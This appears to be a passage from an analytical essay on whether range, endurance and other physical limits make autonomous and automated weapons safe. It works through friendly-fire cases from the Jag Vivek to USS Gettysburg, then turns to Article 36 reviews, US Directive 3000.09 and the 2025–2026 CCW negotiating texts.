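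Her captain, P.M. Mirchandani, disputed the Navy's account. He said he was steering a course given to him by the missile range, which had told him 40 minutes before the impact that he was clear. The Navy promised to investigate. Its list of publicly released inquiries, *JAG Manual Investigations*, includes the 1987 attack on USS Stark but not the Jag Vivek, so the disagreement remains open. Both sides could be partly right. A freighter at 15 knots covers ten nautical miles in 40 minutes, and the Harpoon could fly 65 miles, so the ship could have left the area the range considered dangerous and still been well within the missile's reach.

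The second limit, an inert warhead, prevented an explosion, but the impact of a 1,000-pound missile flying at 684 miles per hour still collapsed part of the ship's superstructure. A live warhead would have done far more damage. The Jag Vivek reached Honolulu under her own power.

A narrower search might have prevented the accident. A Harpoon crew can give the missile the target's range and bearing, so that the seeker turns on near the target, or only a bearing, so that it turns on early and searches along the way. Newspapers did not report which method the pilot used. The Navy knew where the hulk was, so the seeker could have stayed off until the last mile or two. This would have made the exercise less realistic, since a warship at 30 knots can move nearly three nautical miles during the Harpoon's flight of almost six minutes, but it would not have limited the missile's use in a real war.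 The Navy did not say how close the freighter was to the hulk, so it is unclear whether a narrower search would have saved the crewman.

### The Konarak, 2020

On 10 May 2020, the Iranian frigate Jamaran hit the support ship Konarak with a Noor missile, an Iranian copy of the Chinese C-802, while Konarak was putting out practice targets in the Gulf of Oman. According to Overt Defense's *19 Killed in Iranian Naval Friendly Fire Incident* (2020), the missile locked onto the ship instead of the target she had just placed. The armed forces said that 19 crew members died and 15 were injured.

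State television blamed the ship for "not creating enough distance between itself and the target", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *19 dead as Iran warship hit by friendly fire in tense Gulf* (2020). Defense Mirror's *Iranian Vessel Sinks During Anti Ship Missile Testing 19 Dead* instead reports that the frigate fired too early. Both versions imply that the missile was fired before the ship was far enough from the target, but they blame different crews. Defense Mirror also says the ship sank, while the army's statement says she was towed ashore. The navy announced an investigation but doesn't appear to have published the results, so it also remains possible that the frigate's operators selected the wrong radar echo, in which case the missile attacked what they had designated.

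If the seeker did lock onto the ship, it was probably working normally. A steel ship is likely to give a stronger echo than a floating practice target, and the homing rule included no means of identifying the ship as Iranian. No limit on range could have protected the ship, because it was next to the place the missile had to reach. To exclude the ship, the seeker's search area would have had to be narrower than the gap between the ship and the target.

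It would have been much simpler to wait ten minutes, by which time the Konarak, at 15 knots, would have moved more than four and a half kilometres away. The frigate could then have fired with a narrow search, and the only military consequence would have been a ten-minute delay to an exercise.

An inert warhead might also have saved many of the crew. The Noor seems to have carried a live one. *Iran Sinks Warship, Kills 19 in Friendly Fire Incident* (Dahlgren, 2020) describes videos that show the ship heavily damaged and smoking. Only one person died on the Jag Vivek, but the warhead may not explain all of the difference. The Konarak was a much smaller ship, and the missile may have hit a more crowded part of it.

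### Comparing the answers

| Case | Limits in force | Did they hold? | Homing rule as designed? | Would tighter limits have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Conveyor, 12 dead | Late seeker, preset search area, setting for large ships | Apparently all | Yes | Only self-destruction on losing the first lock, which would let chaff defeat the missile |
| Jag Vivek, 1 dead | Closed sea area, inert warhead | Area no, warhead yes | Yes, according to the Navy | Probably a later, narrower search, for a less realistic exercise |
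| Flight 1812, 78 dead | Range of about 250 km, self-destruction | Range yes, self-destruction no or never triggered | Probably | Yes, a timer set for each launch, at little cost |
| Konarak, 19 dead | Distance between ship and practice target | No | Probably | Not a shorter range; a narrow search after a ten-minute wait, at little cost |

None of these missiles seems to have gone beyond its capability envelope, and in each case the wrong ship or aircraft was inside it. The cases count against the third premise of the strong claim, that every outcome inside the envelope is acceptable, but not against the idea that physical limits hold whatever the guidance does. In the exercises, the armed forces tried to make the third premise true by keeping people out of the area. That depends on radio warnings, patrols and timing, and it fails if a ship or an airliner enters the area, even when the missile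 works correctly.

Which physical limits could have helped depends largely on the distance between the intended target and the wrong one. The airliner was so far beyond the drone that even a crude timer would have protected it. The Atlantic Conveyor was about a mile from Hermes, and the Konarak was even closer to the practice target, so a missile able to hit the right object could hit the wrong one with almost the same fuel and the same turn. Protecting a ship that close requires a seeker that can distinguish it from the target, or a crew that waits to fire until the two are farther apart.

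## Defensive systems with narrow limits: ship guns and air defence missiles

Physical limits are most convincing on a weapon that never leaves the vehicle it protects, such as an active protection system on a tank. Small radars on the turret detect an incoming rocket or missile, and a computer works out whether it will hit the tank. If so, the system fires a charge that destroys it ten to thirty metres away. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away arrives in about half a second, so nobody has time to approve the interception. The system is therefore an autonomous weapon, though it attracts little opposition.

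The Drozd, which Soviet forces put on some tanks in the 1980s, also had an unusually safe target profile. It responded only to objects moving at between 70 and 700 metres per second, the speeds of anti-tank rockets and missiles. Pedestrians and buses move much more slowly than 70 metres per second (about 250 kilometres per hour). In the false-attack model, λ, the density of harmless objects that the sensor might confuse with a target, is therefore close to zero, and the system needs almost no object recognition.

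The worst-case test also gives a fairly low figure. The worst policy would fire every charge at people standing beside the tank. If the fragments are dangerous out to 30 metres, the danger area is about 2,800 square metres, less than half a football pitch. In open country the only people in that area are the tank's own infantry, whose commander can keep them back, but in a narrow street there might also be residents. Even so, the premise that every outcome inside the envelope is acceptable is closer to true here than for any missile.

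A rule this narrow also misses some threats. A grenade dropped from a drone at 100 metres reaches only about 44 metres per second, so the Drozd would not have fired at it.

### How Phalanx selects targets

Phalanx does a similar job for ships over a longer distance. It is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own search radar and tracking radar on the same mount. The gun selects a target in five steps:

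1. The search radar detects an object, and the computer discards it if it is moving away.
2. The computer checks that the object's speed lies between a minimum and a maximum.
3. It calculates whether the object is on course to hit the ship, or could still turn and do so.
4. The tracking radar follows the object, and the gun opens fire.
5. The radar also follows the bullets, and the computer corrects the aim by the distance between them and the object.

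A ship's crew can require an operator to approve each engagement or let the defensive gun fire by itself. A missile skimming the sea at 300 metres per second crosses the gun's effective range of about 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so an operator who has to think before approving will probably be too late.

Phalanx has no way to request identification from an aircraft. Its target profile is based on movement, so a friendly aircraft flying low towards the ship can match it.

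The gun can also hit things beyond its effective range. It has a good chance of hitting a missile at 1.5 kilometres, but its bullets can fly about 5.5 kilometres, reaching an area about 13 times as large as the one in which the gun is useful. The software decides when to open fire, so the shorter distance is a soft limit, and the worst-case test should use only the longer one.

### Phalanx accidents

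On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri was shelling Iraqi positions ashore. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes two separate alarms that day. In the second, that afternoon, the crew of HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had dynamited and warned the other ships that a missile was probably coming. USS Missouri fired chaff, which fell between her and the frigate USS Jarrett. Jarrett's Phalanx, already in automatic mode, locked onto the chaff and fired. Some of its bullets hit USS Missouri, two or three miles away, but nobody died. The Department of Defense's *Friendly-fire Incidents* lists one Phalanx case among the war's accidents with depleted uranium ammunition.

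There was no missile to shoot at. Chaff drifts with the wind, so a strict minimum target speed should have excluded it, and it is unclear why the gun's speed check did not. The battleship was well beyond the gun's effective range but within reach of its bullets.

Two tighter limits might have protected USS Missouri. The crew could have blocked the gun from firing towards her. Seen from four kilometres away, a ship 270 metres long spans at most four degrees of the horizon, so a blocked sector of ten degrees would have covered her and removed only a thirty-sixth of the gun's field of fire. But this is a soft limit, because the sector would have had to move as the ships did. A hard limit would be to use self-destructing shells, as the land-based version of Phalanx does. These blow up a little over two kilometres out, so that they don't land on a town, and would not have reached USS Missouri.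 The Navy prefers solid bullets because they are better at piercing a missile's warhead.

A similar accident killed an officer on USS Iwo Jima in October 1989. During an exercise off the American east coast, the Phalanx on USS El Paso hit a target drone, then fired again at the falling wreckage, and bullets struck the Iwo Jima's bridge. Like the missiles that kept searching after losing their targets, the gun kept attacking after it had hit the drone.

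The Japanese destroyer Yūgiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft on 4 June 1996, during an exercise west of Hawaii. The aircraft was flying at 700 feet and 340 knots, towing a target for the ship's Phalanx gun, according to TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The gun locked onto the aircraft instead. Both aviators ejected, and the destroyer's crew rescued them.

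A Japanese navy official first suggested a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). The Japanese investigation later blamed the gunnery officer for ordering the gun to fire before anyone contacted the aircraft to confirm its position, and the captain for failing to notice (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

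Whether a delay would have been enough depends on the length of the tow cable, which the two countries disputed. American officials said the target was about 2.5 miles behind the aircraft. At 340 knots that is a gap of 23 seconds, and the aircraft would have been out of effective range before the target arrived. A Japanese official said the cable was only 100 metres long, which is a gap of just over half a second, too short for any gunnery officer to time an order. The American figure seems more likely, since firing live ammunition at something 100 metres behind a crewed aircraft would be reckless.

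Phalanx has since gained cameras, which let an operator see what the gun is pointing at. The cameras were also an upgrade for attacking surface targets so, as in other cases, the same sensor also widens the range of targets the weapon can attack.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a ground-based system whose longer-range missiles can reach aircraft more than 100 kilometres away. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it was used to defend against ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft, but that its crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which, like the HARM, home in on radars. The Board examined two cases in which Patriots shot down allied aircraft, killing three aircrew in all, and one in which an American aircraft attacked a Patriot.

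Late on 22 March, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew. The best account is the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot's computer classified objects by their flight profile and other characteristics, including whether they answered an identification signal. Its profile for anti-radiation missiles was based on the many types available worldwide, and was so broad that an aircraft descending towards the radar fitted it.

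The inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. For example, if those missiles were much faster than an aircraft coming in to land, a higher minimum speed would have excluded the Tornado.

The identification friend or foe (IFF) system should have saved the aircraft anyway. A ground station sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. IFF can confirm that an aircraft is friendly but not that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with broken equipment also fails to reply. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and there was no warning in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted signal, Mode 4, but had not loaded the codes for the simpler Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft also used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory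 factor, but loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled both modes.

The software only put a symbol on a screen, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire the missile. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had not focused on recognising false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider picture of the airspace. They followed their rules of engagement when they fired. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

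A distance rule could have forced the crew to wait, for example by letting them fire at a suspected anti-radiation missile only once it was within ten kilometres. A real missile travelling at 600 metres per second would then be 17 seconds away, and an interceptor averaging one kilometre per second would meet it after about six seconds, still six kilometres out. The Tornado would have had more time to turn off its course towards the radar, but the crew would have had little or no time for a second shot at a real missile.

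On 2 April a Patriot shot down an American F/A-18 returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk and killed its pilot, Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The radar data were probably wrong. A broad target profile is unlikely to explain the error, because a ballistic missile falls much faster than any F/A-18 can fly. Scharre's later book on autonomous weapons describes a false missile track and an officer who ordered the launchers to be ready. The system was in automatic mode, so the missiles launched without a separate order to fire. With no ballistic missile to hit, they hit the F/A-18.

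Every rule based on speed or height, including the one on the tank, protects aircraft and buses only if the sensor measures their movement correctly.

On 24 March, the pilot of an American F-16 mistook a Patriot battery in Iraq for an enemy missile site and fired a HARM, a missile designed to home in on radar emissions, at its radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* says the Patriot had mistakenly tracked the aircraft first.

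These errors were extremely rare. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, and about 60 Patriot units were on the ground, so a unit might have observed a friendly aircraft on up to 2.5 million occasions. Patriots shot down two, or less than one per million. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so 18 per cent of the 11 objects they attacked were friendly. The error rate would have to fall to about one in 250 million to reduce the expected number of friendly aircraft lost in such a war from two to 0.01.

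The Board made the same point by noting that there were about 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. It described Patriot's operation as "largely automatic", with operators trained to trust the software, and considered this design suitable for heavy missile attacks. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles into the same airspace, two mistakes would have been 0.2 per cent of the total, but the design was poorly suited to airspace full of allied aircraft.

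The IFF failures were also unsurprising, because Mode 4 had performed poorly in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed the problem. It recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft and giving operators more control.

### When people misidentify the target

People are not reliably better than software at deciding when to fire, so more human control may not be a good remedy. In the next three cases, a crew member or commander decided to fire, and software classification was less directly to blame than in the Tornado case.

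On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter coming to attack them. The captain approved firing two missiles about seven minutes after take-off.

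The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's Aegis system, which combines its radars, computers and weapons, had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Members of the crew, however, reported that it was descending and associated it with a military code. The crew also sent radio warnings, some on a civilian emergency channel, but the airliner did not respond.

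A fixed target rule would probably have done better than the crew in this case. A rule against firing at any aircraft that is climbing on a known air route and sending a civilian code would have spared Flight 655. An enemy could exploit such a rule by copying a civilian code, but it would also have to climb, which would make attacking the ship harder. A limit on the missile's range would have helped only if it also kept the ship from hitting a real F-14 at the same distance.

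Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq. Iranian air defence crews expected retaliation. About three minutes after take-off, one crew fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran's investigators said the crew had moved their launcher and failed to realign it with north, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. An aircraft leaving the airport therefore seemed to be approaching Tehran from another direction. The operator took it for a cruise missile, could not reach his command centre and fired without the approval he needed. Canadian investigators found no evidence that Iran's leaders had planned the attack, but blamed them for leaving the airspace open while missile crews were on high alert.

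The launcher was a Tor, which has a range of only about 12 kilometres. That is short for an air defence missile, but it did not protect the airliner because the launcher was near an international airport. Parking it 20 kilometres farther away would have put the airliner out of range, but would have left whatever the launcher was guarding undefended. Closing the airport for the night would have protected the airliner without weakening the defences.

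### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea in December 2024, when Houthi forces in Yemen were firing drones and missiles at American ships. Shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December, Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier. Her crew had misidentified the first jet as an anti-ship cruise missile. The jet's two aviators ejected just before Gettysburg's missile hit it.

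The crew of the second aircraft watched this happen, then saw another missile turn towards them. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the pilot lit the afterburners, saw the missile's motor burn out and felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind. The missile's limited energy may well have saved them. This is the only clear sign in these cases of a physical limit helping the people under attack, and the margin was perhaps 30 metres.

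The Navy published its investigation a year later. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) explains that several systems that should have identified the aircraft had failed or were working badly. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had gone down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF had been failing for weeks, but those on watch did not know it wasn't working. They thought all friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had labelled the two F/A-18s "unknown". The ship had also reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed and restored it only shortly before the engagement. The radar aircraft overhead was having problems too.

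A Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem was "not just a cruiser issue" and existed across the fleet. It was therefore a common-mode failure, even though only one ship shot down an aircraft. The Navy has spent more than $55 million since the incident correcting faults in Aegis.

The investigators still held the captain responsible. Task & Purpose quotes their finding that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent", because the ship had enough information to avoid the mistake. They also blamed the organisation around him. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training as a cause. It also lists a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

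Someone called "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, but the officer running the carrier group's watch did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. The cruiser had fired both missiles within about a minute, so even a quick order might have come too late for the second aircraft. A quick order would have mattered more if the cruiser had gone on to fire at a third aircraft, which its crew had also targeted.

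A shorter range would not have protected the aircraft, because they were landing on the very ship that the missiles were there to defend.

### What might have prevented each accident

The table leaves out USS Iwo Jima, about which less is known.

| Case | Did the physical limits hold? | Mistake | Most promising remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Missouri, 1991 | Yes | Chaff for a missile | Blocked firing sector or self-destructing shells |
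| A-6, 1996 | Yes | Aircraft for its towed target | Waiting for the aircraft to pass |
| Tornado, 2003 | Yes | Aircraft for an anti-radiation missile | Tighter target profile, or waiting |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes | Aircraft for a ballistic missile | Checking the track before each launch |
| Patriot radar, 2003 | Yes | Friendly radar for an enemy one | Sharing the positions of friendly batteries |
| Flight 655, 1988 | Yes | Airliner for a fighter | Reading the ship's own data correctly |
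| Flight 752, 2020 | Yes | Airliner for a cruise missile | Closing the airport |
| F/A-18, 2024 | Yes | Aircraft for a cruise missile | Working IFF, or a better decision by the captain |

The physical limits held every time, so these cases do not refute premise 2 of the strong claim. The tank's system differs from the others in how many harmless objects come within its reach. Nothing harmless flies at a tank at 200 metres per second from 50 metres away, but airliners routinely fly at that speed within 100 kilometres of a Patriot battery or a cruiser. Once the range is long enough to include ordinary air traffic, safety depends on software, IFF and judgement to tell one fast object from another.

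A weapon that stays on its platform can also do harm. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun malfunctioned during an exercise and killed nine soldiers near it. A Phalanx can fire a 1,550-round magazine in about half a minute, and under the worst policy it would fire every round into the nearest ship. H*(E) is low for a ship alone at sea, but ships that need defending usually sail with others, which raises it.

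### The attacks these systems stopped

A list of accidents is unfair to defensive weapons, because it leaves out the people they protected. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened their defended areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the nine caused damage or casualties. *Patriots Hold Your Applause* (2003) quotes a more sceptical analyst, Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, who argued that these missiles were slower and easier to hit than the Scuds of 1991, and that Patriots could not handle Iraq's low-flying cruise missiles. The Board accepted that the ballistic missiles were fairly slow, but thought they were harder to intercept because of their short range and the need to hit them high up in case they carried chemical weapons.

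Between October 2023 and the Gettysburg accident, Houthi forces tried to attack US Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times. In January 2024 a cruise missile came within about a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. The land-based version has destroyed more than 100 rockets and mortar rounds over bases in Iraq. Some of those would have missed anyway, so the number of interceptions does not measure lives saved, but the systems have very likely protected more people on their own side than they have killed.

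Holding fire can also be the deadlier mistake. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit USS Stark with two Exocet missiles and killed 37 sailors. The frigate's Phalanx gun was on standby and never fired. The captain of USS Vincennes knew this when he took his ship into the same waters a year later.

Patriot's worst failure was also of this kind. On 25 February 1991, a Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery there had been running for about 100 hours, and a rounding error had put its clock out by a third of a second. As a result, the software searched for the Scud more than half a kilometre from its actual position, and the battery never engaged it. A worst-case test of an air defence missile has to count these 28 deaths as well as the three aircrew killed in 2003.

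## How weapons reviews and treaty texts use physical limits

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states that have joined the protocol to review the legality of new weapons. When a state develops, buys or adopts one, it must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The protocol doesn't prescribe a method, appoint an inspector or require the state to publish its findings.

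An Article 36 weapons review is less demanding than the worst-case test, under which reviewers would assume the weapon has the worst possible objective. The states that drafted Article 36 understood it to cover a weapon's normal or expected use, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. Reviewers can therefore assume that the weapon pursues the objective its makers describe, with the error rates that testers have measured.

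Physical limits bear most directly on Article 51(4) of the protocol, which forbids three kinds of indiscriminate attack. These are attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, attacks with weapons that cannot be directed at one, and attacks with weapons whose effects cannot be limited as the protocol requires. Biological weapons are the usual example of uncontrollable effects, because an infection can spread from soldiers to anyone they meet.

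A small battery and a small warhead help limit a weapon's effects, but the protocol doesn't set a maximum size. Compliance also depends on where the weapon is used, so a drone with one kilogram of explosive can break the rule over a market even though a torpedo with forty times as much can satisfy it in mid-ocean. Lawyers disagree about whether a commander who sends a drone to attack any tank it finds is directing the attack at a specific military objective. The argument that the commander is doing so seems much stronger if the drone searches one valley that holds a tank battalion than if it searches half a province.

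### From test results to conditions of use

In practice, reviewers spend most of their work turning test results into conditions on a weapon's use. Suppose testers fly a drone past 1,000 civilian vehicles and it mistakes 20 of them for military ones. The estimated error rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.2 to 3.1 per cent. But if every flight was over farmland in daylight, the reviewers know very little about the error rate at night or among buildings. They can ask for more tests or approve the drone only for farmland in daylight.

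Other measurements become conditions in the same way. The distance fragments fly sets a minimum distance from civilians, and the drone's range helps determine how close to a village a crew may launch it. The armed forces put these conditions into manuals, training and rules of engagement. The conditions work only if the crew knows and obeys them, because they don't physically restrain the drone.

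A software update can change the drone's error rate overnight, while its battery and warhead stay the same. If the manufacturer retrains the recognition software every week, last month's tests are weak evidence of how this week's drone will perform. Reviewers can either repeat the tests after each update or look for places where the drone would be lawful even if its software were very bad.

### One drone in three places

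The small drone from the range calculations, which can fly 18 kilometres in 20 minutes, shows how much it matters where a weapon is used. Suppose it attacks military vehicles without human approval, and its fragments are dangerous out to 15 metres. It flies six kilometres to the search area, then searches a strip 12 kilometres long and 500 metres wide, an area of six square kilometres. As in the earlier examples, it recognises 80 per cent of real targets and mistakes one civilian vehicle in fifty for a target, and there is one real target for every two square kilometres.

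A navy wants to use the drone 40 kilometres from the nearest land, against landing craft that carry tanks on their open decks. With a wind of 10 metres per second behind it, the drone could reach 30 kilometres from its launch point. A fishing boat at 10 knots could travel about six kilometres during the flight. If a patrol aircraft finds no civilian vessels within 36 kilometres of the launch point just before launch, the drone can reach only military vessels and any boat the patrol has missed.

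Suppose the patrol misses one boat per 1,000 square kilometres. Nobody has tested the software on fishing boats, so the reviewers assume it attacks every one it sees. Even then, only about 0.25 per cent of its attacks would be on fishing boats, and a software update wouldn't change that figure. The reviewers can therefore approve the drone for this use almost regardless of its recognition software. But the approval would need a condition about surrender, because a landing craft still matches the target profile after its crew has raised a white flag.

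An army wants to use the same drone along a front line that most civilians have left, with one civilian vehicle for every 20 square kilometres. The formula from the false-attack model again puts the share of false attacks at about 0.25 per cent, but this time the figure depends on the software's low error rate. That rate is an average for civilian vehicles, so the figure leaves out military ambulances, which the law protects and which often have the same hulls as armoured troop carriers. If there is one ambulance for every 50 square kilometres and the drone attacks half of those it passes, the share of false attacks rises to 2.7 per cent.

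Reviewers might approve the drone for the front line if it passes separate tests on ambulances, the army has surveyed the area within the last few hours, and a geofence keeps the drone out of the villages behind the front. The geofence is needed because the villages are within 18 kilometres, so the drone has enough battery to reach them.

In a town with 200 civilian vehicles per square kilometre, by contrast, the drone searches for about 30 seconds on average before attacking something, and 91 per cent of its attacks are false. Using it there would almost certainly be indiscriminate. To reduce false attacks to 0.25 per cent of the total, the software could mistake only one civilian vehicle in 200,000 for a target. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would have to fly the drone past about 600,000 civilian vehicles without a single mistake.

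Even an attack on the right target would put residents of the town at risk. The fragments cover about 700 square metres, and with 3,000 residents per square kilometre, about two people would be in that area on average, though many residents would be indoors. Somebody has to judge whether destroying one army truck justifies that risk, and the answer will differ from truck to truck.

| | Empty sea | Front line | Town |
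|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest reach in still air | 18 km | 18 km | 18 km |
| Warheads | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Share of attacks that are false, as tested | not tested | 2.7% | 91% |
| Share if the software attacks every non-target it sees | 0.25% | 15% | 99.8% |
| Worst available policy | Attack a boat the patrol missed, or the launching ship | Attack a crowd in a village | Attack the biggest crowd in the town |
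| Likely result of the review | Approve, with a condition on surrender | Approve only with conditions that depend on software and fresh surveys | Refuse, unless a person approves each attack |

The reviewers give three answers about the same set of physical limits. Halving the drone's battery would not make its use in the town acceptable, because the drone needs only 30 seconds to find something to attack. The *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), similarly sets out scenarios in the air, on land and at sea, each with questions about whether using an autonomous weapon would comply with the law.

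### Directive 3000.09 and British practice

The United States has not joined Additional Protocol I, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. A separate policy for autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain further input from an operator before continuing.

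The 2012 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 said autonomous weapons should be designed to complete engagements within the timeframe their commanders and operators intended, but it didn't mention area. The January 2023 revision added area, which matters most for weapons with long endurance. A Harpy loitering munition could attack within the intended two and a half hours and still be hundreds of kilometres from where its commander expected.

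The directive doesn't specify whether hardware or software should enforce these limits. The small drone's battery enforces a 20-minute limit by itself, but only software can keep the drone inside a box five kilometres wide. Meeting the requirement to end an engagement also usually depends on software. If an enemy jams the link, the drone can't get further input, so its onboard guidance has to detect that something is wrong and abort the attack.

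Senior officials have to approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The directive exempts some supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or very large attacks. The exemption probably covers both Phalanx and Patriot. It is easy to justify for Phalanx, a gun whose bullets fly a few kilometres, but harder to justify for Patriot, whose missiles can reach airliners 100 kilometres away.

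The 2023 version of the directive seems to have remained in force in 2026, since Sari relies on it in his working paper of that year. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), updated in March, confirms that American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. The directive is policy, not law, so the Department can change it without Congress. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior officials' review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

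The United Kingdom, a party to the protocol, published a description of its Article 36 review process in 2016. Military lawyers examine a weapon at several stages of procurement. They ask whether a treaty bans or restricts it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, whether troops can use it discriminately and whether it would do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment. They also consider how the law is likely to develop. A physical limit could help with the question about discriminate use, but it has no bearing on whether a treaty bans the weapon. The UK doesn't normally publish individual reviews, so outsiders can't tell how much weight its lawyers give to range or endurance.

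### The Geneva text of December 2025

States have also discussed new rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty that includes the landmine protocol. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts on the subject, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group's latest task was to agree on possible elements of a future treaty or other instrument.

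The GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapon systems) had a draft by December 2025, its *Rolling text* (2025). Part III would forbid using such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires in the circumstances. This wording resembles Article 51(4) but adds "anticipated". The capability envelope also helps with anticipating effects, since it gives an upper bound on the harm in advance. But an upper bound is a crude forecast. The small drone will kill at most the people near one explosion, and a commander also needs to know how likely those people are to be in a bus.

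Section III.7 lists five measures states should use to ensure human judgement and control. Measure A puts the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations. The other four concern limits on the weapon or its mission.

Measure B restricts the scale of the operation, including the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements a weapon can undertake autonomously. These correspond closely to the quantities in the false-attack model. The text doesn't attach numbers to them, whereas the landmine protocol specifies 30 and 120 days. Numbers would be hard to choose because a limit of ten minutes, for example, would be ample for an acoustic torpedo but would make a Harpy useless.

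The reference to "scale" matters for single-use drones launched in large numbers. Each drone can make only one attack, so only a limit on the whole operation would restrict them.

Measure C addresses the weakness of soft limits. It would prevent a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission. For example, a drone that found no targets inside its geofence could not enlarge it. The measure applies to the weapon's software and doesn't address an enemy who effectively moves the geofence by sending a false position signal.

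Measure D calls for a weapon that people can deactivate in time "and/or" one with a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization. Either is enough, so a munition with a timer and no radio could comply. So could one with a radio and no timer, though nothing would stop it if it lost its link. Self-deactivation is also easy to achieve, since a battery that runs down permanently is enough, though a rechargeable one might not count. The measure sets no minimum reliability for any of these mechanisms.

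Measure E would confine the weapon to "a defined perimeter" and restrict it to military objects. The perimeter would usually be a geofence, and the restriction would depend on the target profile. Section III.7 therefore relies heavily on soft limits, although a battery or sensor can help enforce some of them.

### What changed before the September report

The UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) lists two drafts of the final report, from 7 July and 3 September, before the adopted version, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The official adoption date is 4 September, but the chair had stopped the clock and the group's meeting ran into the early hours of the next day.

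The July draft still had most of the measures. Human Rights Watch's statement to the group, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), lists limits on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements, a guarantee that only a human can change the target and mission parameters, and the ability to deactivate or neutralize the weapon. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a special role in promoting the law of war, pointed out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the draft no longer had the restriction to military targets.

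On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, circulated a revision. He had removed a paragraph against states making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that they couldn't use lawfully. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that morning's meeting, that some delegations would not accept "shall", while "should" risked weakening existing obligations.

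The revision also added the words "as feasible" to the paragraphs on human judgement. Sri Lanka objected that this would turn a legal duty into an operational preference, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). A commander who wanted to launch a thousand drones at once could say that judging each area beforehand wasn't feasible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, feared that states might treat the measures as a list of options.

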